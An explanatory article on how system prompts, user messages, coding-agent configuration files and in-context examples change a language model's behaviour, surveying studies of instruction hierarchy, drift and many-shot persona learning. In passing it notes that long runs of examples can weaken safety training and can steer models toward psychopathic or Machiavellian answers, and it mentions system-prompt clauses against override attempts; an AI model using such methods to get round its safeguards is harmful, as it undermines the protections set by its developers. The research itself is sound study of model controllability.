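# Persistent context and one-off prompts: how each changes a language model's behaviour

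## What persistent context and one-off prompts are

A large language model is a program that continues text. People can influence its behaviour with persistent context, which is an instruction that accompanies every turn of every conversation, as when a bank tells its chatbot to stay polite and discuss only banking. They can also use a one-off prompt, which is a request made once in the middle of a chat and not repeated. Neither method changes the model itself.

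Researchers have used several kinds of experiment to study how much persistent context and one-off prompts each change a model's behaviour, over what range of questions, and for how long. Comparing the two takes some care because a message that a user types once normally stays in the text the model reads for every later reply, so it is less of a one-off than it seems. A system prompt also differs from an ordinary message in more ways than its permanence.

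### How a chat model produces a reply

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The glossary of *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) equates one token with roughly three quarters of an English word. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the sequence and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that are set in training and don't change during a conversation.

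As a language model processes each token, a mechanism called attention lets it use information from earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, and each one assigns weights that add up to one across the tokens so far, then combines their information in those proportions. The fraction of the weight that falls on a given stretch of text, such as the system prompt, is that stretch's attention share. Researchers can measure it in any model whose internals they can access.

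The input to a chat model is a list of messages, each labelled with a role. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the roles are system (messages from OpenAI), developer (the programmer or business that builds an application on the model), user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool (the output of programs the model calls, such as a web search). In Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, part of the manual for its Claude models, the system role belongs to the operator of the application. Under both arrangements, the "system prompt" is the text that carries the developer's or operator's label and normally comes before the conversation on every turn.

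Labels matter most when instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. A later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank, and assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own. In August 2026 OpenAI revised the document that sets out this order, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to it. The order describes intended behaviour and doesn't show how reliably models follow it.

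The model retains nothing between replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that, by default, they must send the full conversation history every time. When a user writes a tenth message, the application therefore sends the system prompt, the nine earlier messages, the nine replies and the new message, and the model computes its answer from all of them. The transcript consists of the messages, replies and tool results so far.

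Some features hide this. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but the model still processes the earlier tokens and OpenAI still bills for them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a technique that lets a server reuse its earlier processing of the start of the input if that part hasn't changed. This saves time and money, but the reply still depends on the whole input.

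A model's context window is all the text it can draw on for its next reply, and it has a maximum size in tokens. When a long conversation exceeds that limit, ChatGPT drops part of the history, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still use. An instruction that has been dropped can affect later replies only through earlier replies that it shaped and that are still in the window.

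### Forms of persistent context

A system prompt may contain a plain rule or a persona, meaning a character, role or set of traits for the model to show. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "You are a rockstar programmer who always writes comments". A system prompt can also contain a constitution, a longer document that states the values and conduct its authors intend for a model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers can put a constitution into the context, train a model on it, or do both, but only the copy in the context is persistent context.

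Coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps, load a standing project file. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, looks for one named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, the contents of CLAUDE.md arrive as a user message immediately after the system prompt, so they persist like a system prompt and sit in nearly the same position, but with a different role label. When Claude Code compacts a long session by replacing older turns with a summary, it rereads the main project file from disk and puts it back into the context. Anthropic warns that an instruction the user gave only in the chat can disappear.

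Stored user memory carries text from one conversation into others. Claude Code keeps notes on a user's corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever is less, into every new session. The model writes these notes, and the user may never have read them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes memory and custom instructions as features of the product around the model. They still affect replies only through the context.

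Context is called persistent because its text recurs, whether or not the author means the instruction in it to last. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) contrasts "Find a Spanish restaurant", a request for the moment, with a rule to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search, which applies until the user changes or withdraws it. A user can state such a lasting rule in a single message, and a developer can put a passing remark in a system prompt.

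### What "one-off" can mean

A message that a user types once usually stays in the transcript, and the application submits it again on every turn. The model's input therefore contains the message as well as the system prompt. The two differ in their role labels, their positions, and what happens to them when the context window overflows or the program compacts the session.

A transient injection is text that an application inserts for a single reply and then removes. Anthropic offers this as a beta feature, the turn-scoped system message, mainly for reminders to an agent working through a series of tool calls. The text stays in the model's context until the next user message or tool result arrives. After that it uses no tokens, although the developer keeps it in the list of messages. The reply produced with the injection remains in the context, as does, with some models, hidden reasoning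 that the application passes back on later turns. The injection can affect later replies only through this remaining text. If a developer replaced it with a reply and reasoning from a run without the injection, the context and the probabilities of every later reply would be the same as if nothing had been injected.

Input from an earlier conversation doesn't carry over to a new one unless the product stores it. For example, a user who asks Claude Code to remember a preference for French turns a one-off request into persistent context for later sessions. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) warns researchers that earlier chats can influence outputs unless memory across sessions is disabled. The paper's own experiments used independent calls without any memory feature.

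### The behavioural landscape

Comparing these cases requires a description of what a model tends to do. A model's behavioural landscape in a given context is the set of probabilities that it shows each behaviour on a fixed list in reply to each test situation, or probe, in a fixed set. The notation *p*(*b* | *q*, *c*) means the probability of behaviour *b* in reply to probe *q* when context *c* precedes it. If *c* holds no persona or special instruction, these probabilities describe the model's default behaviour. The effect of a text is the difference between *p* with the text in the context and *p* without it.

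Experimenters estimate the probabilities by sampling replies and counting how many show the behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), for example, uses the same evaluation questions with several wordings of a system prompt and scores 100 replies for each wording. With 100 replies, the estimate for a behaviour with a true rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two prompts could easily be due to chance.

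The definition of a behaviour includes the probes used to measure it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines rare, severe behaviours jointly by the model, the metric and the distribution of inputs, so the same model can have different rates when the questions change. Probes also have to isolate the behaviour. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that a free-form reply may reflect the trait under study or just the model's general helpfulness. Its 3,200 probes therefore contrast two equally sensible courses of action, such as imposing fixed categories at the outset or working from a loose arrangement.

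A text's effect on a model's behaviour has a strength, a breadth and a duration, which need to be measured separately. Strength is how much the requested behaviour changes. Breadth is how far the change extends to questions and behaviours that the text does not mention. *Behavioral Couplings* tests for breadth by using system prompts that request one behaviour and counting replies that show another, which none of the prompts mentions. Duration is how the change develops over later turns, both while the text remains in the context and after it has gone. For example, an instruction could completely determine the next reply and affect nothing else, while a persona could slightly change many answers throughout a conversation.

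### One instruction, given four ways

One of the system prompts that Li and colleagues use is "Always reply in French". They pair it with the probe question "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a language-detection program scores the reply from 0 to 1 by its confidence that the text is French. This score measures the strength of the prompt's effect. The effect would be broader if the model also began, for instance, to recommend French restaurants or adopt a more formal tone. Asking the probe question at later and later turns measures the effect's duration.

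A developer who wants a model to reply in French can say so in the system prompt, in the user's first message or in an instruction injected for a single turn. The developer can also give no instruction and instead supply a transcript with twenty earlier replies in French, since Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant messages by hand. These four methods differ in role label, position, repetition and the amount of surrounding text.

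| Version | Role label | Position | Repetition | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Ahead of the conversation | One copy, present for every reply | Grows with each turn |
| First user message | User | Start of the conversation, after any system prompt | One copy, present until the window overflows or the program compacts the session | Grows with each turn |
| One-turn injection | System or user | At the end, next to the new reply | One copy for a single reply, then none | Everything up to that turn |
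| Twenty French replies | Assistant | Throughout the transcript | Twenty examples and no instruction | Twenty user messages, plus the bulk of the replies themselves |

The system prompt and the first user message both stay in the context, and both fall further behind the latest question as the conversation grows. An experimenter can place the same sentence in either one to test the effect of the role label. If the user-message version also includes a neutral system prompt of similar length, the label is the main remaining difference. Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages allow a test of position, because the sentence can keep the system label and appear later. With both tests, an experimenter can vary label and position independently and estimate the effect of each.

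The right comparison for the injection is the same system message inserted at the same point and left in place. The two contexts are identical for the current reply and differ only from the next user message onward. If both then contain the same first reply, any later difference comes from the continued presence of the instruction. Comparing the injection with an ordinary system prompt would mix the effect of persistence with the effect of distance, since the injection sits beside the question and the system prompt may be thousands of tokens back.

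The twenty French replies raise a harder problem, because a successful instruction produces them too. After twenty turns under the system prompt, the next reply may be in French because of the instruction, the earlier replies, or both. An experimenter can separate these effects by writing the twenty replies by hand, in French or in English with the same content, and testing each transcript with and without the instruction. The separation is imperfect, because a transcript in which twenty English answers follow an instruction to use French also shows an assistant ignoring its instructions, which may itself affect the next reply.

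Every such comparison has to keep the model version, wording, probes and sampling settings the same. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) holds its input examples fixed and varies only the prompt. The amount of text is harder to hold constant, because each extra copy of an instruction adds text. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) uses a window of 8,192 tokens that discards the oldest text first. A lone system prompt eventually drops out of such a window, and repeated copies fill it sooner. Neutral filler in place of the extra copies would keep the length equal.

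The test must also not remind the model of the rule. Li and colleagues take a finished conversation and replace the user's message at a chosen turn with the probe. Zhu and Yuan split the dialogue into two branches. The model answers the next request in one and restates the rule in the other. They score compliance in the first branch, which never includes the restatement.

### What each kind of study can show

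Placement experiments move one sentence between roles and positions, and can show which role or position gives it the most influence. Dose-response experiments vary the number of examples to measure in-context learning, which is the change that examples in the context cause in a model's outputs while its weights stay fixed. The French transcript would be the twenty-example condition in such an experiment. Prompting with dozens to thousands of examples, or "shots", is called many-shot prompting. Dose-response experiments can show how the effect grows with the number of examples, provided they control for prompt length.

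Long-conversation tests look for drift, a change over a conversation away from the behaviour that an earlier instruction asked for. They can show that a model told to reply in French does so less often by the fiftieth turn, but on their own they can't show whether the cause is distance from the instruction, the amount of text or the user's fifty English messages. To find the mechanism, researchers measure attention or other activity inside the model. Li and colleagues caution that a fall in attention share as drift sets in shows only that the two occur together. Evidence of a cause requires an intervention on attention.

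Carry-over is the effect of an earlier input or reply on later replies to different questions, and experiments on it test most directly what effect a one-off prompt leaves behind. Reminder experiments put an earlier instruction into the context again, which is known as re-injection. They can show whether a model resumes following an instruction it had stopped following, though a reminder changes position, repetition and volume of text all at once. Comparisons with training set a written instruction against a change in the weights that aims at the same behaviour and takes up no room in the context. Observations of deployed products include real users and real system prompts but allow less control, since a company that rewrites a prompt may also replace the model or change the memory feature in the same week.

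## The same instruction in different places: system prompt, user message and standing file

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fact about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They used six commercial models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. The prompt identified the user as a member of one of 50 demographic groups, such as socialists, Buddhists or union leaders, and the model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50. A sentiment classifier, a small model that rates the tone of a text, scored the negativity of each description from 0 to 1.

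The researchers scored how negatively each model described a group to users from different groups, and measured bias as the highest score minus the lowest. Averaged over the described groups, this bias was higher when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user message by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini Flash. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.003 lower. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality", but when the user message gave the same identity, it described them as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

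In a second task, the models ranked four candidates for a scarce resource, such as an organ transplant, in 40 scenarios. Compared with a prompt that gave no identity, stating an identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more than having the user state it, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompts only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints came from the user.

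These comparisons change the wording as well as the placement. The system-prompt version gave the user's identity and instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user-message version stated the identity after "I am" but didn't ask the model to adapt its answer, and its system prompt asked only for a helpful assistant. Some replies began as if the model itself had the identity, such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". Neumann and colleagues treat these replies as errors, but the instruction to stay true to the identity makes them more likely.

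Wording alone can change results of this kind. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with six types of cue, including names and explicit statements, that conveyed the same user attributes. Responses to the different cues correlated strongly overall, but the choice of cue could still change the conclusions about bias. The large figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore measures the combined effect of that system prompt's wording and placement. To isolate placement, an experimenter would have to put the same two sentences in the user's message.

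### The same rules under two labels

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, put the same block of text either in the system prompt or, with the system prompt left empty, at the start of the user's message. The block held between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. In both versions the rules came before the essay request, so the role label was almost the only difference.

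A program checked each rule. When the block of 160 rules was moved to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.8 points for a smaller Qwen model, and did not detectably change for Claude Sonnet 5. No model ever followed all 160 rules at once.

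The label has a modest effect here, and its direction depends on the model. But nothing in Eliav's user messages contradicted the rules, and a priority order between roles only matters when a model can't follow both instructions.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, built such conflicts from six pairs of requirements:

- English or French
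- all capitals or all lower case
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences or fewer than five
- including two given keywords or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or less than twice

They combined each pair of requirements with 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them.

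Given one requirement alone, the six models met it in 74.8% to 90.8% of replies. When the system prompt and user message conflicted, they followed the system prompt far less often. The average was 9.6% for Qwen-7B, 10.1% and 16.4% for two Llama models, 29.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.8% for GPT-4o and 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt helped most of the models, and the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simpler prompts.

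Attributing a requirement to a CEO or an expert majority influenced the models more than putting it in the system prompt. Geng and colleagues also put both requirements in one user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of surveyed experts and the other to a minority. Among replies that met exactly one requirement, GPT-4o-mini had followed the system prompt in 47.5%. It followed the CEO in 70.0% and the expert majority in 77.8%. For Qwen-7B the figures were 14.4%, 54.0% and 65.8%. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social hierarchies from ordinary text, long before any training on system and user roles.

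More recent models do much better, though on a different test. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) gave 32 model configurations 499 scenarios in which the user asks for something the system prompt rules out, such as a banned word or topic. The models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a refusal can count as success here, whereas Geng and colleagues required the model to carry out one of two formatting demands.

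Compliance also varied widely with the kind of rule. Across all the models, it was 97.1% for rules that limit the conversation to a permitted topic, but only 53.2% for a ban on calling any tool. McCauley and colleagues also tested firmer wording in the system prompt, keeping its label and position the same. They added clauses that included an order to ignore attempts to override the prompt, and mean compliance on 99 shared scenarios rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. For Qwen 3 235B, it rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

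### Separating the label from the order

In both benchmarks the system instruction comes first and the user's instruction comes later, close to the task. A model that ignored roles would score well if it followed whichever instruction came first, and badly if it followed whichever came last. An obedience rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is responding to the system label or to the order of the instructions.

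In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about language, format and style. In one condition, the first instruction was in the system prompt and the second was in the user's message. In the control condition, both were in a single user message. They estimated the effect of the system label by comparing how often the models followed the first instruction in each condition.

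The models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of conflicts. The estimated effect of the label was +45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, +20 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and +19 for a smaller Gemma 4 model. It was negative for three others: −29 for Llama 3.1 8B, −26 for Llama 3.3 70B and −15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two more Gemma models showed almost no effect. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, has a chat format with no separate system role. The software pastes the system text into the user's turn, so one would expect an effect near zero.

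This control still changes something besides the label, because it puts two instructions that shared a message into separate messages. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that this separation has a large effect. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, the Qwen models both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one user message, but only 23% to 63% did when the same instructions came in two user messages.

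The negative estimates for the Llama and Qwen models may therefore come partly from the message boundary rather than the system label. The positive estimates for gpt-oss and the two Gemma 4 models are harder to explain by the boundary, since it should lower them.

Laddha and colleagues also ran a more direct test of the label. They put a line of policy in either a real system message or a user message, then followed it with a conflicting line from the user, a tool or a saved note. Both versions of the policy had the same heading, which identified the text as the operator's policy. (For gpt-oss, which has separate system and developer roles, they used the developer message.) In tasks about which tool to call or which file to write, the models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points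 and appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off.

When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. In replies where gpt-oss took an action, it followed the policy in most cases.

### How training attaches priority to a label

A model receives a role label as a few marker tokens in the sequence. These tokens influence which of two conflicting instructions the model follows only as far as training has taught it to favour the instruction with a particular label. Developers teach this preference with examples of conflicting instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) traces the approach to Wallace and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models to follow lower-priority requests that fit with higher-priority instructions and to ignore those that conflict. The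 2026 paper adds a way to make such examples automatically. The method takes two instructions for processing a text and runs a Python program for each to get its exact answer. The two answers are then used as training data, with one preferred over the other.

Suppose one training example has a system prompt that asks for French and a user who asks for English, and training favours the French reply. The next example swaps the languages, and training favours the English reply. Language doesn't predict which reply is favoured, so the model has to rely on another feature, such as the system label, which always predicts it.

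In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI project, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards replies for passing a check. The model's average score on 16 tests of the priority order rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those tests involve adversarial users, so the gain isn't specific to ordinary disagreements. It does show that the system prompt's extra authority comes from training, which changed the model's weights, since the prompt was no earlier in the context and repeated no more often than before.

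A system prompt also comes first, so a model trained on such data could learn to favour text near the beginning rather than text with the system label. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that this happens. They trained Llama 3 8B to treat system text as instructions and user text as material to work on. The model did this well until they put neutral sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main system instruction. The same sentences had much less effect when they came after it.

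Wang and colleagues changed only the position numbers, which encode each token's place in the sequence, to rule out the content of the added sentences as the cause. As the numbers placed the system instruction further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. Training on examples with neutral text in front reduced the problem. So did a fixed gap in the position numbers between system and user text, which marked the boundary between the two roles more clearly.

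OpenAI trained gpt-oss on an explicit priority order of system, developer, then user messages. This may explain why, when instructions conflicted, it followed the developer message more often than the Qwen models followed the system prompt. The families differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a before-and-after test on one model. Writing the order into the prompt is only a partial substitute for training. Laddha and colleagues gave every instruction a priority number and stated that the lower number takes priority. Even with two levels, no model reliably followed that rule in 95% of usable replies.

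### A standing file in a coding agent

A project file such as CLAUDE.md is a third place to put an instruction, early in the context but without the system label. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find out which features of the file affect whether the model follows a rule in it.

The rule required the agent to start the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". After each session, a program parsed the code and counted the functions that complied. Without a configuration file, the agent added the comment to none of 524 functions. With the rule near the top of a 250-line file, it added the comment to 67.7% of functions. McMillan then varied four features, running 50 sessions per condition across five coding tasks.

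| Feature | Conditions | Functions that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

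None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect, but the evidence for no effect is stronger for two of them. McMillan's Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contradicting rule. For position and number of files, the data only rule out differences of more than about six percentage points.

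McMillan's result for position is consistent with the advantage that Laddha and colleagues found for the first of two lines, because their lines competed with each other, whereas McMillan moved a single rule through text that didn't conflict with it. The contradiction that McMillan tested was also fairly mild. It set a general ban on ordinary comments inside functions against a specific demand for one comment that an audit system supposedly needed.

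The task affected compliance much more than the layout of the file did. The agent complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button component, 71.3% when it built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The last two tasks needed similar numbers of functions, so the amount of code can't explain the gap between them.

Compliance also fell within sessions. On average, each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. At a constant rate, that would take compliance from 70% to about 57% over ten functions, but the decline varied by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the analytics page and by 4.5% on the sidebar, with no detectable overall trend when the agent added a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still marked 55% of the functions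 after it.

McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis rather than in a planned test, so it needs replication, though it appeared in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second, larger codebase. The design can't isolate a cause because several things change with every function the agent writes. The rule lies further back, the context holds more text, and there may be more unmarked functions for the agent to imitate. Each session also answered a single request, unlike a conversation of many turns with a standing instruction.

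### Why a placement effect is not a persistence effect

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe system prompts as guidelines that "last throughout conversations" and user prompts as requests that mostly concern the immediate exchange. This is a fair description of how people use them, but if a sentence has more effect in the system prompt than in a user message, persistence is not necessarily the reason.

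The experiments on user identities, essay rules and conflicting requirements can't support that step. In each, the researchers scored the reply to a single user turn, and both versions of the text were in the context for that reply. Both lasted equally long, so duration can't explain any difference between them. The model's input doesn't include whether the application will send the text again on the next turn, so that can't change the current reply.

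Persistence could matter indirectly, because a model trained on many conversations in which system instructions apply to every turn might learn to treat the system label as the sign of a lasting rule. But that would still be an effect of the label, and it would appear in the first reply even if the developer deleted the system prompt right after it.

The argument's premise is also unreliable. The system label made the instruction more effective on some models and less effective on others, and in the tool and file tasks it did worse than a heading in a user message. McMillan's experiment doesn't fill the gap, because it varied the layout of persistent text. Every condition with a configuration file made the rule available from the start of the session, and no condition included the text for one step and then removed it.

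A direct test would label an instruction such as "Always reply in French" as either a system prompt or a user message and, under each label, either keep it or delete it after the first reply. This would show whether keeping the instruction helps as much when it is a user message as when it is a system prompt.

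## How many examples it takes to change a behaviour

A system prompt that asks for French remains a single instruction however long the conversation gets, but every reply adds another example to the context. If enough replies are in English, the model may continue in English despite the instruction. To predict when this happens, we need to know how the effect of examples grows with their number and how it combines with the effect of an instruction. Experiments have answered the first question fairly well for simple behaviours, but most answers to the second are still inferences.

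### Examples as evidence

In-context learning is commonly described as Bayesian inference, a rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. During training, a model learns how different kinds of text continue. The text in its context then serves as evidence about which kind the model is continuing. This account describes the model's outputs and doesn't imply that the model performs this calculation internally.

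Suppose the earlier replies in a transcript could come from an assistant that always answers in French or from one that answers in the user's language. One French reply to an English question is strong evidence for the first, because the second is much less likely to produce it. Twenty French replies to French questions would give no reason to expect French in reply to an English question, because both assistants are equally likely to produce them.

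*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested this idea on two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The prompts contained two, four or eight examples that either fitted several rules or singled out one. The models were more accurate when the examples singled out one rule, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew.

Models also differ in which pattern they pick up. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the examples shared an accidental pattern, such as always having the same answer, and the correct answer to the test question broke it. OLMo 3 7B strongly tended to continue the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version more often did the underlying task, though this ability could break down suddenly during training.

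### The belief-dynamics model

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turned the Bayesian account into an equation that predicts the probability that a model shows a behaviour after a given number of examples. The two possibilities in the equation are a target concept, such as a particular persona, and its complement, which covers all behaviour that doesn't fit the persona.

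The derivation uses odds. A persona with a probability of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the examples by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the examples under the persona divided by their probability under its complement. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after the examples = log odds before the examples + log likelihood ratio

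Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, and positive log odds mean the persona is more likely than not. The sigmoid function converts log odds back into a probability: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

To find the likelihood ratio, Bigelow and colleagues assume that every answer inconsistent with a concept lowers that concept's log likelihood by the same amount. In their experiments every example fits the persona, so each of the *N* examples lowers only the complement's log likelihood. The log likelihood ratio should therefore grow in proportion to *N*.

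In practice, each further example adds less. Earlier research had found that the negative log probability a model assigns to the *n*th example falls roughly as a power law, *A*/*n*^*α*. The sum over *N* examples is approximately *A*/(1−*α*) × *N*^(1−*α*). Bigelow and colleagues use this sum instead of linear growth, and write *γ* for the constant *A*/(1−*α*). Every example counts equally when *α* is 0, and returns diminish faster as *α* approaches 1.

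The last term describes activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it processes text. To make the vector, the researchers record the activations for answers that fit the persona and for answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. A multiplier, *m*, sets the strength, and a negative *m* pushes the model away from the persona. If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, steering along that direction should change the log odds in proportion to *m*. The full equation is:

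log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *b* (which stood for a behaviour in the earlier notation) is the log odds with no steering and no examples.

The paper's Equation 5 has a minus sign in front of the log odds inside the sigmoid. With the standard sigmoid, that would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate. The minus sign appears to be an error, because Equation 3 doesn't have one and the measured probabilities rise with the number of examples.

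The persona becomes more likely than its complement when the log odds pass zero. If they start below zero, the number of examples needed to reach this crossover is:

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / *γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to show the probability of the behaviour for three starting points. With no steering (*m* = 0), *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the log odds are *b* plus the square root of *N*.

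| Examples | *b* = −2 | *b* = −4 | *b* = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 36 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

The crossover comes at 4 examples when *b* is −2, 16 when *b* is −4, and 36 when *b* is −6.

Four examples add 2 to the log odds in every column. This raises the probability by 38 percentage points when *b* is −2, but by less than two points when *b* is −6. An experimenter who tried only four examples might conclude that they had no effect on the least likely behaviour, although they had raised its log odds by the same amount.

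The first example adds 1 to the log odds, and the sixteenth adds about 0.13. If real models behave like this, the first example has a larger effect than any later one, but that effect is easiest to see in behaviours the model was already fairly likely to show. Measurements of how broadly a one-off prompt changes behaviour would then depend partly on which behaviours the experimenter chose to count.

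### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five persona datasets, which cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by repeating one answer.

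The context contained up to 128 earlier questions as chat turns, each with the answer that fitted the persona. The researchers read the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a new question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as the equation predicts. Positive steering made the steep rise happen after fewer examples, and negative steering made it happen after more.

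The equation's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities across the five datasets. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossover points, and with Gemma-2-9B, both were 0.97.

The held-out data came from steering strengths that the researchers left out when fitting *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α*. The correlations therefore show that the equation can predict the effect of an untried steering strength, but they don't show that it can predict how many examples a persona will need if its curve hasn't been measured.

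The number of examples needed varies considerably. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after a few, and the equation fitted it equally well. The correlation was lower, 0.87, for traits the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science. Learning swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences took substantially more examples than the personas did, and the correlation for that task was 0.96. Long runs of examples can also weaken behaviour that safety training has instilled.

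The equation sets one concept against its complement, whereas a real assistant has many possible behaviours. Most of the tests used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and every persona example agreed with the target, so the experiment didn't test mixed transcripts. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", which the equation doesn't predict. The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses.

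In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers containing biographical facts about a historical character, such as Charles Darwin, without naming the character. They then asked the model about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person. The model adopted the character's identity in 0.3% of replies after four facts, 25.1% after ten, 46.9% after 20 and 50.4% after 32.

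The last figure combines characters with very different results. The more famous ones reached 80% to 100%, while some obscure ones stayed at 0%, so no single crossover point describes both groups. Taken alone, the figure could be misread as showing a model that is undecided between two identities.

### Thousands of examples, and their order

In the belief-dynamics equation, every further example has some effect, however small. Accuracy on some tasks does keep rising as many more examples are added. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave models examples of how to sort short texts into categories, such as 77 types of bank enquiry. For a version of Llama 2 7B that could read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets. Accuracy sometimes continued to rise beyond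 2,000 examples.

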